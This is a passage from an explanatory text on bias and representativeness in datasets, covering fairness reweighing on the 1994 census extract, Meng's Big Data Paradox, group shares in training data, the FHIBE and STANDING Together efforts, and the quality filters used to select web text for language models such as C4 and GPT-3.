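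Ding and colleagues tested how much the choice of cut-off matters by rebuilding the dataset with dollar incomes and training a model on each of several versions, with cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000. For each model, they measured how much groups differed in the share of people labelled high earners (demographic parity) and in the share of actual high earners correctly identified (equal opportunity). Both differences, and the model's accuracy, varied substantially with the cut-off.

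Ding and colleagues tested three standard methods for making predictions fairer and found that they reduced accuracy much more with an income cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A researcher who tested a method only on the usual dataset, which uses the $50,000 cut-off, might therefore conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy. More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used that dataset by 2021.

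The high bar also makes models look unusually good at predicting women's incomes. A simple model reached 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% for women, which implies about 81% for men. But guessing that no woman earned more than $50,000 would be right 89.1% of the time. ISO/IEC's definition of data bias concerns how well a system performs, and this model performs worse for men. By the disparate impact ratio, women are the disadvantaged group, so an auditor who had to report which sex the data are biased against could defend either answer.

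Ding and colleagues found that more data did not necessarily reduce disparities, even in new datasets they built from a much larger survey, with up to 3.2 million records for a single task. They also found that the same fairness method had very different effects in different US states. A developer who wants equal rates must therefore choose between equality across the country and equality within each state, and the two choices give significantly different results.

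### Reweighing

Suppose the card company decides that its model should not learn the link between sex and income. Kamiran and Calders describe four ways to prepare the training data. The company could delete the column for sex and those that correlate most with it. It could change some of the labels, which they call massaging. It could duplicate some records and drop others. Or it could leave every record as it is and give each one a weight, which is called reweighing. The formula, as set out in the documentation of Holistic AI, a company whose software includes the method, amounts to

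weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The top of the fraction is how common a combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it is in the data. Women are 33.1% of the extract and high earners are 24.1%, so without any link between the two, high-earning women would be about 8.0% of the records. They are 3.6%, and each of them gets a weight of about 2.20. The same calculation gives the other weights:

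| Group | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-earning women | 1,179 | 2.20 | 2,594 |
| Other women | 9,592 | 0.85 | 8,177 |
| High-earning men | 6,662 | 0.79 | 5,247 |
| Other men | 15,128 | 1.09 | 16,543 |

High earners are now 24.1% of both sexes, and the ratio is 1. But as a description of 1994, the weighted table overstates the women's rate by 13.1 percentage points and understates the men's by 6.5. As in the hiring table, reweighting has replaced the group disparity with a statistical bias.

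To reach the same totals by massaging, the company would have to falsely relabel about 1,415 women as high earners and about 1,415 men as not high earners. Reweighing keeps every entry true but distorts how much each one counts, which is harder to see.

The weights also leave women at 33% of the table, so a supplier could report that it had eliminated "representation bias", as ETSI measures it, without adding any women. The formula also determines how much each group's hiring rate changes, without anyone discussing it. The manager in the hiring example closed the gap by raising the women's hiring rate to the men's 20%. Reweighing that table would lower the men's rate and raise the women's until both were 16%, because it keeps the overall rate fixed.

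Holistic AI promises in its documentation that training on the weighted data "ensures that the learned model is free from discrimination". This is too strong, because the weights remove the overall link between sex and income but leave sex linked to other columns. If men in the data work longer hours and long hours predict a high income, a model may still pick more men. Kamiran and Calders found something similar when they only removed the sensitive column. The discrimination did not always go away, because other columns carried the same information. They call this the redlining effect.

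Kamiran and Calders changed only the training data and tested their models on untouched records. They write that, in general, a model can be more accurate if more discrimination is allowed. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcomes. In their example of an employment bureau, companies had favoured white men for senior jobs, so the records only partly represent what the bureau wants to learn. A model that stops copying those companies will be less accurate on their records, but it may choose better candidates. This defence of lower accuracy is weaker for the census extract, because the label records what the company wants to know, which is who earns more than $50,000.

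### Cleaning data and making them fairer

In *Data Quality and Fairness*, Azzalini, Cappiello and colleagues (2023) tested whether repairing data for fairness makes them less accurate, and whether repairing them for accuracy makes them less fair. They used the census extract and predicted income with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

First they deleted up to 90% of the values and filled the gaps in two ways. One method drew replacements at random, in proportion to how common each value was. At least half of the cells still matched the original, and the fairness scores rose as more values were deleted. The other method always inserted the rarest value. It damaged accuracy badly, and fairness improved until about 60% of the values were missing, then fell quickly.

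Destroying data surprisingly made them fairer, which Azzalini and colleagues attribute to how the filled-in labels were distributed among men, who are over-represented. A simpler explanation may be that random replacements weaken every connection between columns, including the one between sex and income. A table of pure noise, which has no such connections, would have a disparate impact ratio close to 1.

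Azzalini and colleagues then applied two methods for reducing bias. Correlation Remover, which rewrites the other columns so that they no longer correlate with sex, improved the fairness scores slightly but cut accuracy from 1.0 to 0.6. Optimized Preprocessing, which changes the data as little as possible, left accuracy unchanged but improved only one of the three fairness scores. They conclude that data quality trades off against fairness, and that the right technique depends on the goal of the analysis.

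That conclusion partly follows from how they measured accuracy, as the share of cells that matched the original table. They assumed the table was perfect, so any method that rewrites cells had to score below 1.0. Reweighing rewrites none and would have scored 1.0, despite getting the women's rate wrong by 13 points. The experiments are good evidence that methods differ in how heavily they edit a table, but they don't show how far the results moved from what people earned in 1994, and they cover only one dataset and one type of model.

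### Deviation from which norm?

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to find a principle behind these choices. In their 2017 paper *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, David Danks and Alex John London treat bias as deviation from a standard. They point out that there are several standards, so data can match a statistical standard while departing from a moral one. Waters and Honenberger's account of bias as a broken symmetry is similar, and both accounts require people who call data biased to say which norm they are using.

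Naming the norm should prevent some confusion. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) describes debates about algorithmic bias as acrimonious, with people talking past one another, and recommends separating where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. The survey's interviewers, for instance, may have recorded a pay gap that employers caused. But Danks and London's definition works equally well with a bad norm, so an insurer could measure bias as deviation from its most profitable prices.

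Sina Fazelpour and Danks extended the approach in *Algorithmic Bias: Senses, Sources, Solutions* (2021), where the deviation can be in a system's output, its performance or its impact. The card company needs this distinction because its system's output would favour men, who would see more of the advertisements, while its performance would be better for women if it resembled the model that Ding and colleagues tested. The impact is unclear, because a premium card with a high annual fee may not benefit its owner much. Using the disparate impact ratio means assuming that the outcome it counts is favourable.

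Ansgar Koene, a former chair of the IEEE working group, offers a principle that does choose a norm. He suggests in IEEE's article that a difference in a system's decisions is probably unwanted bias if it cannot be traced to task-relevant differences in the input. The recruitment tool that ranks file names clearly fails this test. The test also explains why Clifton's shop may turn away people who cannot pay.

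Working hours are a harder case. They are relevant to income, and CDEI treats them as a "legitimate risk factor" in part of its demonstration. The company could then show the card to men and women at different rates, as long as the difference came from the hours they worked. But CDEI also points out that women may work fewer paid hours because of social pressure to stay at home and raise children. Anyone who accepts this explanation will think that correcting for hours hides part of the unfairness. Car insurance is also a problem for the principle, since a driver's sex was relevant to the task and the court still ruled out using it. Task relevance is therefore a good first filter for bias that serves no purpose, but it can't identify every bias that people have reason to reject.

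### Two worldviews

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian looked for the source of such disagreements in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, which first appeared in 2016. They separated what a decision-maker wants to know, such as an applicant's ability, from what is in the data, such as exam results. Nobody can observe the first directly, so people have to assume how the two are connected.

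Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the records are a reasonable guide to the underlying quality, so a fair system treats people with similar records similarly. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not really differ in that quality, so a gap in the records is a sign that something went wrong in producing them. Someone who holds the second view has reason to use reweighing, while someone who holds the first would think it damages good data.

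The choice between the worldviews can change with the quality being considered, so it is less a matter of temperament than their names suggest. "We're all equal" is a poor description of American incomes in 1994, but a much more plausible assumption about men's and women's ability to do an office job. The same person could sensibly leave the census extract unchanged and reweigh the hiring table.

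Sometimes the assumption can be tested. Kamiran and Calders imagine researchers who visit hospitals in different regions and record whether patients are anxious. The patients in Eindhoven seem more anxious than the rest, but the researcher there may be quicker to see anxiety. Removing the difference between regions makes sense if it comes from the researchers rather than the patients. The team could check this by sending two researchers to the same patients. Similarly, a firm could check whether the women it hired went on to do better at work than the men, which might suggest that it had held the women to a higher standard. It would still learn nothing directly about the women it turned away.

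Such tests can show that the data are inaccurate about people, but they can't help with the insurance case, where the data were accurate and the court still required equal prices. In that case, "we're all equal" was a rule about how to treat people, so accident statistics could not refute it.

Kamiran and Calders give a similar example from lending. A borrower who loses their job may be able to rely on family to keep up the mortgage payments, which matters to the bank but is very hard to observe. If family support correlates with ethnicity, the bank could predict defaults better by using ethnicity as a proxy for it, which they describe as unethical and illegal. The card company can avoid this problem more easily because it wants to know people's incomes and could ask for them directly.

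## What makes a dataset representative, and of whom

A firm can check every record, decide which biases it will accept, and still have data about the wrong people. Buyers try to avoid this by asking for representative data. ISO/IEC uses "representative" for data that closely match a target population, but the word has other senses, and a dataset can be representative in one sense and not another.

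### Miniatures, typical cases and spokesmen

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the arguments about representativeness back to 1895, when the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could stand for the whole. One critic objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". Kiaer wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population, with its variety and extremes as well as its averages. In one survey he picked people by arbitrary features, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody's preferences could affect the choice. In another he used the census to match his sample to the country's industries and geography.

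Neither method can produce a sample that matches the population in every respect. A sample that matches it by industry may still be unusually healthy. No small sample can match it on every combination of age, job, health and opinion, so someone has to choose which attributes matter.

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued how people used the word "representative". According to Chasalow and Levy, people sometimes used it just to praise data. Its other meanings included a miniature of the population, a typical case, a sample free of selective forces, and a sample that covers the population's variety.

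Studying a typical case is risky because someone has to decide what is typical. Helen and Robert Lynd wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life" for *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. They also wanted one with few Black and foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an American industrial city. They left Muncie's Black residents out of their results, but many readers still took the book as a description of America.

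Coverage requires enough people of every relevant kind, whatever their share of the population. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji call a dataset "user-representative" if it represents each subgroup of users equally. If 90% of users belong to one group, such a dataset does not match the actual proportions of users.

A representative can also be someone who speaks for others, as a member of parliament does. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for their neighbours because they knew more than their neighbours did. The system changed in the 1920s, partly because neighbours had been misleading the reporters, and farmers then reported only on their own farms. Choosing exceptional farmers became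 a problem, because their crops might be exceptional too. Random sampling eventually solved that problem, but it ended the farmers' long-standing part in producing the figures. Similarly, a company that adds a thousand photographs of some group to its dataset has given that group no say in how anyone uses the photographs.

### Representative of whom

Except when "representative" is used only as praise, all of these meanings need a target population, which can't be determined from the data alone. The hiring table, in which 40% of the applicants are women, represents the people who applied. But if half of the qualified people nearby are women, it doesn't represent the people who might have applied. Checking the rows won't reveal this, because the table has no rows for people who never applied.

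A developer could aim to represent today's users, everyone the system affects, or the world's people, and these groups can be very different. The users of a self-driving car sit inside it, so a carmaker whose data perfectly represented its customers might know little about the pedestrians the car has to avoid. People whom a system serves badly also tend to stop using it, so they are underrepresented among today's users. Aiming to represent the whole world avoids that problem, but it spends much of the budget on people who may never come across the system.

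The population a dataset is meant to represent may also be a future one. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Chasalow and Levy recount that campaigners answered that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent people who would live their lives in freedom. The campaigners also argued that Black customers had a right to equal treatment regardless of the figures.

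### Why 2.3 million records can be worth 400

Once someone has chosen the population, how badly a sample misses it is partly a matter of arithmetic. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error in an average:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the value varies between people. The term for data quality is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and having a high value. If people with high values tend to stay out, ρ is negative and the sample mean is too low. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded values are true.

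Meng estimated ρ for a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, which looks negligible. Now suppose that 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, had answered with the same correlation, and that Trump's true support was close to half, so that σ is 0.5. Then

error = −0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

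or 2.5 percentage points too low. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and for a random sample of 400 people it is 0.5 / √400, which is also 2.5 points. So the 2.3 million answers are worth about as much as 400 random ones.

A small difference in response rates is enough to cause this. If half of all voters support Trump, the correlation is −0.005 when about 0.95% of his supporters answer and 1.05% of everyone else does. In a random sample, the correlation is typically about 1/√N in size, where N is the size of the population. For a town of 40,000 people that is 0.005, so chance alone could easily produce a correlation of this size there. For 230 million voters it is about 0.00007. This is why Meng finds that a given correlation does more harm, relative to a random sample, as the population grows.

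An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a standard error of 0.03 points, but the estimate was wrong by about 75 times as much. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A commenter quoted in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on the problem, says the paradox comes from error bars that show only the sampling error when they should show the total error. This is correct, but calculating the total error requires ρ, which can't be estimated from the sample alone. Meng could estimate it because the election results showed how people voted.

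Covering a larger fraction of the population does help. With the same correlation, a dataset that covers 80% of the population would have an error of about an eighth of a point, as good as 160,000 random records. If the correlation were 0.05 instead, the same dataset would be only as accurate as about 1,600 random records. ρ also depends on what is being estimated, so fitness for use is part of the formula itself. The people in a dataset could be a poor guide to how the country votes but a good guide to its average height. Meng therefore insists that data quality is always quality for a particular study.

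### Proportional or equal shares

Random sampling doesn't settle everything either. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to group A and 10% to group B, and a researcher can collect 1,000 records to estimate what share of people would answer yes to some question. If that share is near one half in both groups, the standard error for a group with n records is about 0.5 / √n. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points for three ways of dividing the records between the groups.

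| Records from A and B | Group A | Group B | Whole population | Gap between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 and 100 (proportional) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 700 and 300 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 500 and 500 (equal) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The proportional sample is the most representative and gives the best figure for the whole population. The equal sample is perfectly balanced and is better for measuring group B and for comparing the groups. A pollster and a discrimination auditor should therefore want different datasets from the same population, even if they agree on all the facts. The compromise in the middle row reduces group B's error by more than 40% and adds less than 0.2 points to the overall error, but this is only worthwhile for someone who cares about group B's figure.

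The overall figures hold only if the researcher weights the groups back to 90% and 10%. Without weights, oversampling group B would create a statistical bias. If 60% of A and 40% of B would say yes, the true overall share is 58%, but a sample with equal numbers from each group would give 50%. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman argued that "representative" should describe the method of sampling rather than the sample. People can have unequal chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows those chances and corrects for them.

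A bigger budget reduces the conflict. With 5,000 records, a proportional sample would include 500 people from group B, and the standard error for that group would fall to 2.2 points.

### Group shares in training data

Training a model differs from estimating an average. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce its average error over all the records. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of students who are learning English, concludes that each group therefore influences the model in proportion to its share of the records. A group with 2% of the records has little influence, even if the model performs very badly on it.

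In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) tested how much the mix of groups in the training data affects accuracy. They used five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records from online courses, and the 1994 census extract. In each, they kept the number of training records fixed and varied the split between two groups, from all of one to all of the other.

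Overall performance changed little across the middle of the range and got sharply worse only towards the extremes, for example when fewer than a fifth of the skin images came from patients aged 55 or over. Performance for individual groups could change considerably, so a developer who looks only at the overall score may see almost no difference between two datasets that produce very different results for a particular group.

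To explain these results, Rolf and colleagues model the error for a group roughly as

error ≈ a / n_g^p + b / n^q + c

where n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the total number. The constant a is large when a group needs data of its own, and b is large when anyone's data will help. The last term, c, is the error that remains however much data there is, and p and q determine how quickly the returns diminish.

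Suppose a is the same for both groups and p is 1. The split that minimises the overall error is then proportional to the square roots of the groups' population shares. For a 90/10 population this is √0.9 to √0.1, or 3 to 1, so group B should supply 250 of the 1,000 records. Even a firm that cared only about overall accuracy should therefore collect two and a half times group B's share. The part of the error that depends on the split is proportional to 0.9/900 + 0.1/100 = 0.0020 with proportional sampling, 0.9/750 + 0.1/250 = 0.0016 with the best split, and 0.0020 again with equal sampling.

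In the survey, by contrast, proportional sampling was best overall, because errors in the two groups' figures can partly cancel in an average, whereas wrong predictions about different people do not cancel each other.

The square-root rule is more useful as a warning against automatically sampling groups in proportion to their size than as a recipe. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to the data, the constants often differed between groups. With the photographs of animals and vehicles, performance for a group depended almost entirely on the number of records from that group, but with the census extract the total number of records mattered more. They also tried using small pilot samples of book reviews to predict which split of a new 40,000-review dataset would be best for the worse-served genre. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which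 reviews happened to be in the pilot.

Adding more data can make a model worse. In a dataset of 16,965 skin images, one study supplied 7,401, all of benign lesions. Leaving that study out of the training data raised the model's score from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Giving a small group's records more weight is easier than collecting more of them, but it helped mainly when the group was nearly absent from the data, and it helped less than a better split between groups would have. It made little difference on the census extract and made predictions worse on the book reviews. Weighting can increase the influence of the 100 group members in the dataset, but it adds no information about the members who are missing.

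Later evidence is thin and somewhat mixed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports an experiment that removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. The gap between groups in how many true positives the model found mostly stayed the same, and in two cases shrank slightly. The removal had a larger effect on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, where the disadvantaged group had made up nearly half of the training data. The paper suggests that people overemphasise underrepresentation and that other biases may matter more.

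This contradicts Rolf and colleagues less than it seems to. A gap can stay the same while a model gets worse for both groups. Where the same patterns hold for everyone, as they largely seem to in the census extract, records from one group can improve a model's predictions for the other. This may not be true of faces or skin.

Even for face datasets, the number of images per group is a crude measure of representativeness. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) reports an experiment that split the face images under each ethnic label into a more and a less representative half. For the African group, models trained on the two halves differed by nearly three percentage points. For the African and Indian groups, models trained on the more representative half did about as well as those trained on the entire dataset. Doubling the number of images of a group may therefore achieve little if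 the added images are less representative.

### FHIBE, a dataset for finding bias

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's attempt to build a diverse dataset from scratch. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted photographs through data vendors, consented to the use of their images, and described their own age, ancestry, pronouns and appearance. Developers are meant to test models on FHIBE rather than train them on it, so including many kinds of people matters more than matching each group's share of the population.

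FHIBE overrepresents Africa, which has less than a fifth of the world's people but supplies 44.7% of the images. In COCO, a popular dataset of images from the web, Africa's estimated share is 3.0% and North America's is 48.3%. FHIBE is a useful corrective to such datasets, but lower-middle-income economies supply 71.5% of its images and low-income economies only 0.3%. Participants also had to be adults and pass a short English test, which excludes many people who might belong in a global dataset.

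Coverage gets harder as groups get narrower. Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. If a model is right about half the time, its accuracy measured on nine independent images has a standard error of 17 percentage points, and the error is larger if several of the images show the same person. In one comparison, Xiang and colleagues considered only groups with at least ten people.

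The FHIBE researchers found that matching people's demographics isn't enough to make a dataset representative. Software that detects people in images was more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, another test dataset. In FHIBE, much of the difference seemed to depend on how much of the body was visible. In images that showed most of the body, one model's accuracy no longer differed significantly by skin tone. Two auditors using different datasets could therefore find opposite biases in the same software because the people in their images were in different positions.

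Detail of this kind can also suggest a cheaper remedy than collecting more data. Face verification models, which check whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They suggest making the models less sensitive to changes in hairstyle instead of photographing more women.

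Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and rejected almost two-thirds of them, so each image it kept cost about $30. Checks, legal services and the data platform added around $450,000, bringing the total to more than $70 per published image, not counting pay for the 25 staff who worked on the dataset. This is manageable for a test set but probably too expensive for the millions of images that developers use in training.

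To make the dataset more diverse, the vendors offered more money for people who were hard to find, such as older people. Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged some participants to submit photographs of strangers. They removed 3,848 suspicious images, but the people in these were more often older, lighter-skinned, or of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so the demographic mix changed. In effect, the researchers gave up some representativeness to be more confident that everyone in the dataset had consented.

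### STANDING Together, a set of rules for health data

Most developers will use data that somebody else collected, so it helps them to know what the documentation should include. The STANDING Together project tried to work this out for health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them.

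The project used a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds and see revised versions in between. The online rounds had 194, 106 and then 71 participants. No item was dropped in these rounds, since that required at least 75% to vote for exclusion. Then 26 people met for two days in Birmingham, where keeping an item required 70% support. They removed three items and added one.

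Alderman and colleagues say that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, but the country count includes people who only looked at the drafts on the project's website. The Delphi voters came from 25 countries, and on average 15.6% of them were members of the public and 30.5% were computer or data scientists. The project also had a patient committee and an international advisory group, so it consulted more widely than the voter figures show.

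Under the recommendations, users of a dataset should make sure that it "appropriately" represents the intended use population, meaning the people for whom a product can be used, but there are no quotas. Users should also identify in advance the groups that the product might serve badly, include them where possible, and report any that are missing. Creators should document how they chose and defined the groups, and the proportion of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say".

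A duty to look for groups at risk seems better than a fixed quota, since the relevant groups depend on the disease and the country. Caste, for example, affects health in some places but not in others. However, the supplier or manufacturer defines the intended use population, so a company could make its data more representative on paper by narrowing who its product is for. The duty offers some protection against this, though the same company carries out the search.

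Alderman and colleagues also point out that including people in a dataset doesn't guarantee that the data describe them properly. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin, overestimate it in people with darker skin, and more readings from the same devices would repeat the error. They also cite an American algorithm that used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients were in the data, but the algorithm underestimated how ill they were because the health system had spent too little on them.

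### The case against group labels

Checking whether a dataset is representative usually requires labels for people's groups, and some people object to the labels, partly because they impose categories on people. Chasalow and Levy note that calling a dataset representative means treating the members of a category as interchangeable, although the categories are approximate and often contested. Curators of health data sometimes delete the records of patients who fit neither of two gender categories, which makes the table tidier but less representative.

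Privacy is the other main concern. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Even where labels are safe to record, governments and companies can use a shortage of data as a reason to gather more from people who can't easily refuse. Some of those people would rather stay out of datasets, and a 2019 workshop on the subject was called "Please Don't Include Us".

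The usual reply is that without labels nobody can tell whether a group is missing or whether a product works worse for it. As with the census extract, a model can still infer the groups after the labels are deleted. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) reports that models could predict patients' sex from tissue slides with a score of 0.828 and their self-reported race with a score of 0.662, where guessing would score 0.5. A diagnostic model could pick up the same signals and treat groups differently, and an auditor without labels would struggle to notice. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, some developers had stopped checking for bias because they had no responsible way to do it.

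Careful design can reduce the harm. FHIBE records pronouns instead of gender, because gender is often more private, and ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, people could choose several regions of ancestry. They can also withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment. Sony AI collected information on disability and pregnancy but published only totals, which Alderman and colleagues recommend wherever individual labels would put people at risk. Publishing only totals protects people, but a developer who knows only how many people in FHIBE have a disability can't use it to test whether a model works for them.

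The reply is strong for test data, because an audit needs labels only for a few thousand volunteers, not for everyone whose data went into training. It is much weaker against objections to the technology itself. Someone who doesn't want the police to recognise their face in a crowd gains nothing from a dataset that makes the system more accurate for people like them.

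## How quality filters choose the text that language models learn from

An auditor of photographs or patient records can at least ask who is in the dataset, but web pages rarely include their authors' names. There are also far too many pages for anyone to read, so developers of language models rely on quality filters to discard most of the text they collect. The people who design these filters decide which kinds of writing a model learns from.

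### From crawl to training set

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One program extracts the text from each page and another predicts its language. Simple rules remove pages that look like spam or junk, and a further step removes duplicates. Finally, a model scores the remaining pages, and the developers keep those above a cut-off.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied some common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl. Keeping only the English pages left 28.2% of the text. A full set of rules left 13%, and adding deduplication and a quality model left 2.1%. One of the rules requires a page to contain at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with".

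Some filtering rules that look mechanical remove a lot of ordinary writing. C4, an English dataset made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, left out every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues tested C4's rules separately while building a larger dataset, FineWeb, which they describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The punctuation rule improved models the most on a test of sentence completion, but it removed about 30% of the text.

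They looked for gentler rules by comparing more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same crawl. This gave them 16 candidates, and they kept the three that most improved models' scores on standard tests. One of these removes pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. This filters out lists of keywords, but it would also remove a good deal of poetry.

### The blocklist

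C4 also excluded every page with a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this rule. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

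Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of other identities. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

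The researchers also estimated each page's dialect, using a model trained on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. After this filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

The blocklist can't be the main reason for that tiny share, however. Working backwards from the removal rates, African American English was only about 0.11% of the pages before the blocklist. Most of the shortage must come from what is on the web, from the other rules, or from the dialect model, which may not recognise the dialect in text less casual than a tweet. The crawl was also lopsided by country. Just over half of the pages came from computers in the United States, and India, with its huge English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the US. (Many Indian sites may use American servers,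 so this exaggerates the gap.)

Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists, partly because the same word can be insulting from one speaker and friendly from another. They expect models trained on data filtered this way to work less well on text by and about the groups whose pages are missing.

### GPT-3's filter

A blocklist only specifies what to reject. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Brown, Mann and colleagues also specified what they wanted (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). They used WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web as examples of good text, and unfiltered pages from Common Crawl for contrast. WebText consists of pages linked to in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

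They then trained a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gave each new page a quality score between 0 and 1. A "high quality" page was therefore one that looked more like the favoured sources than like an ordinary web page.

OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. It kept a page if

Pareto draw > 1 − score

where the draw is a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. In the software OpenAI used, the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−α, and a larger α makes the filter stricter. The chance of keeping a page is therefore

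P(keep) = (2 − score)^−α

Brown and colleagues set α to 9 to match the distribution of the classifier's scores on WebText. They deliberately included some low-scoring pages so that the model would see text unlike the favoured sources. The table compares their setting with a looser one.

| Score | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 | Chance, α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
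| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

*The Pile* (2021), the paper on an open dataset of the same name, describes the looser setting. The dataset's makers copied OpenAI's rule and chose an α of 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed. They kept 24% of their crawl, and by their own figures an α of 9 would have kept 6%. The same page could therefore be 50 times as likely to get into one dataset as into the other, for reasons unrelated to the page.

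Filtering can also be too strict. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao trained models of the same size on equal amounts of text, filtered with different values of α. Aggressive filtering made the models worse at other tasks. Gao suspected an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful when people optimise for it too hard.

### Whose writing scored well

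OpenAI never released its filter, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), using public substitutes for the favoured sources. Their version distinguished favoured text from ordinary web text with 91.7% accuracy.

To find out whose writing the filter favoured, the researchers needed similar texts by people from different places. They collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, published between 2010 and 2019, and matched the schools to census data about their areas. All the schools used the same website template, so they were not a random sample.

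Student articles scored lower than professional news, which is unsurprising because news sites dominate the open copy of WebText. Subject and style also made a large difference among the students' opinion pieces. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised its score by 9.

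Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores. Each of these differences remained when the researchers controlled for the others, but they were modest. One extra point went with any of the following:

- a county population that was 14 percentage points more urban
- a share of adults with degrees that was 17 points higher
- home values twice as high
- a school four times as large

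Together, these differences give a school in a fully urban county where 70% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 an expected score about 13 points higher than a school in a fully rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. Under OpenAI's rule, an article with a score of 0.50 has a 2.6% chance of getting into the training data, and one with a score of 0.37 has a 1.2% chance, so a 13-point difference can halve the amount of text that gets in.

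Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor predictor of its score. The classifier had no access to anyone's income, so wealth could have affected scores only through what students wrote about and how they wrote. The comparison of schools did not control for topic, and some of the gap may exist because students in cities wrote more about politics.

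Gururangan and colleagues then checked whether the scores agreed with three other ideas of good writing, starting with factual reliability. They scored about 9,900 articles from news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from sites they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference in the scores.

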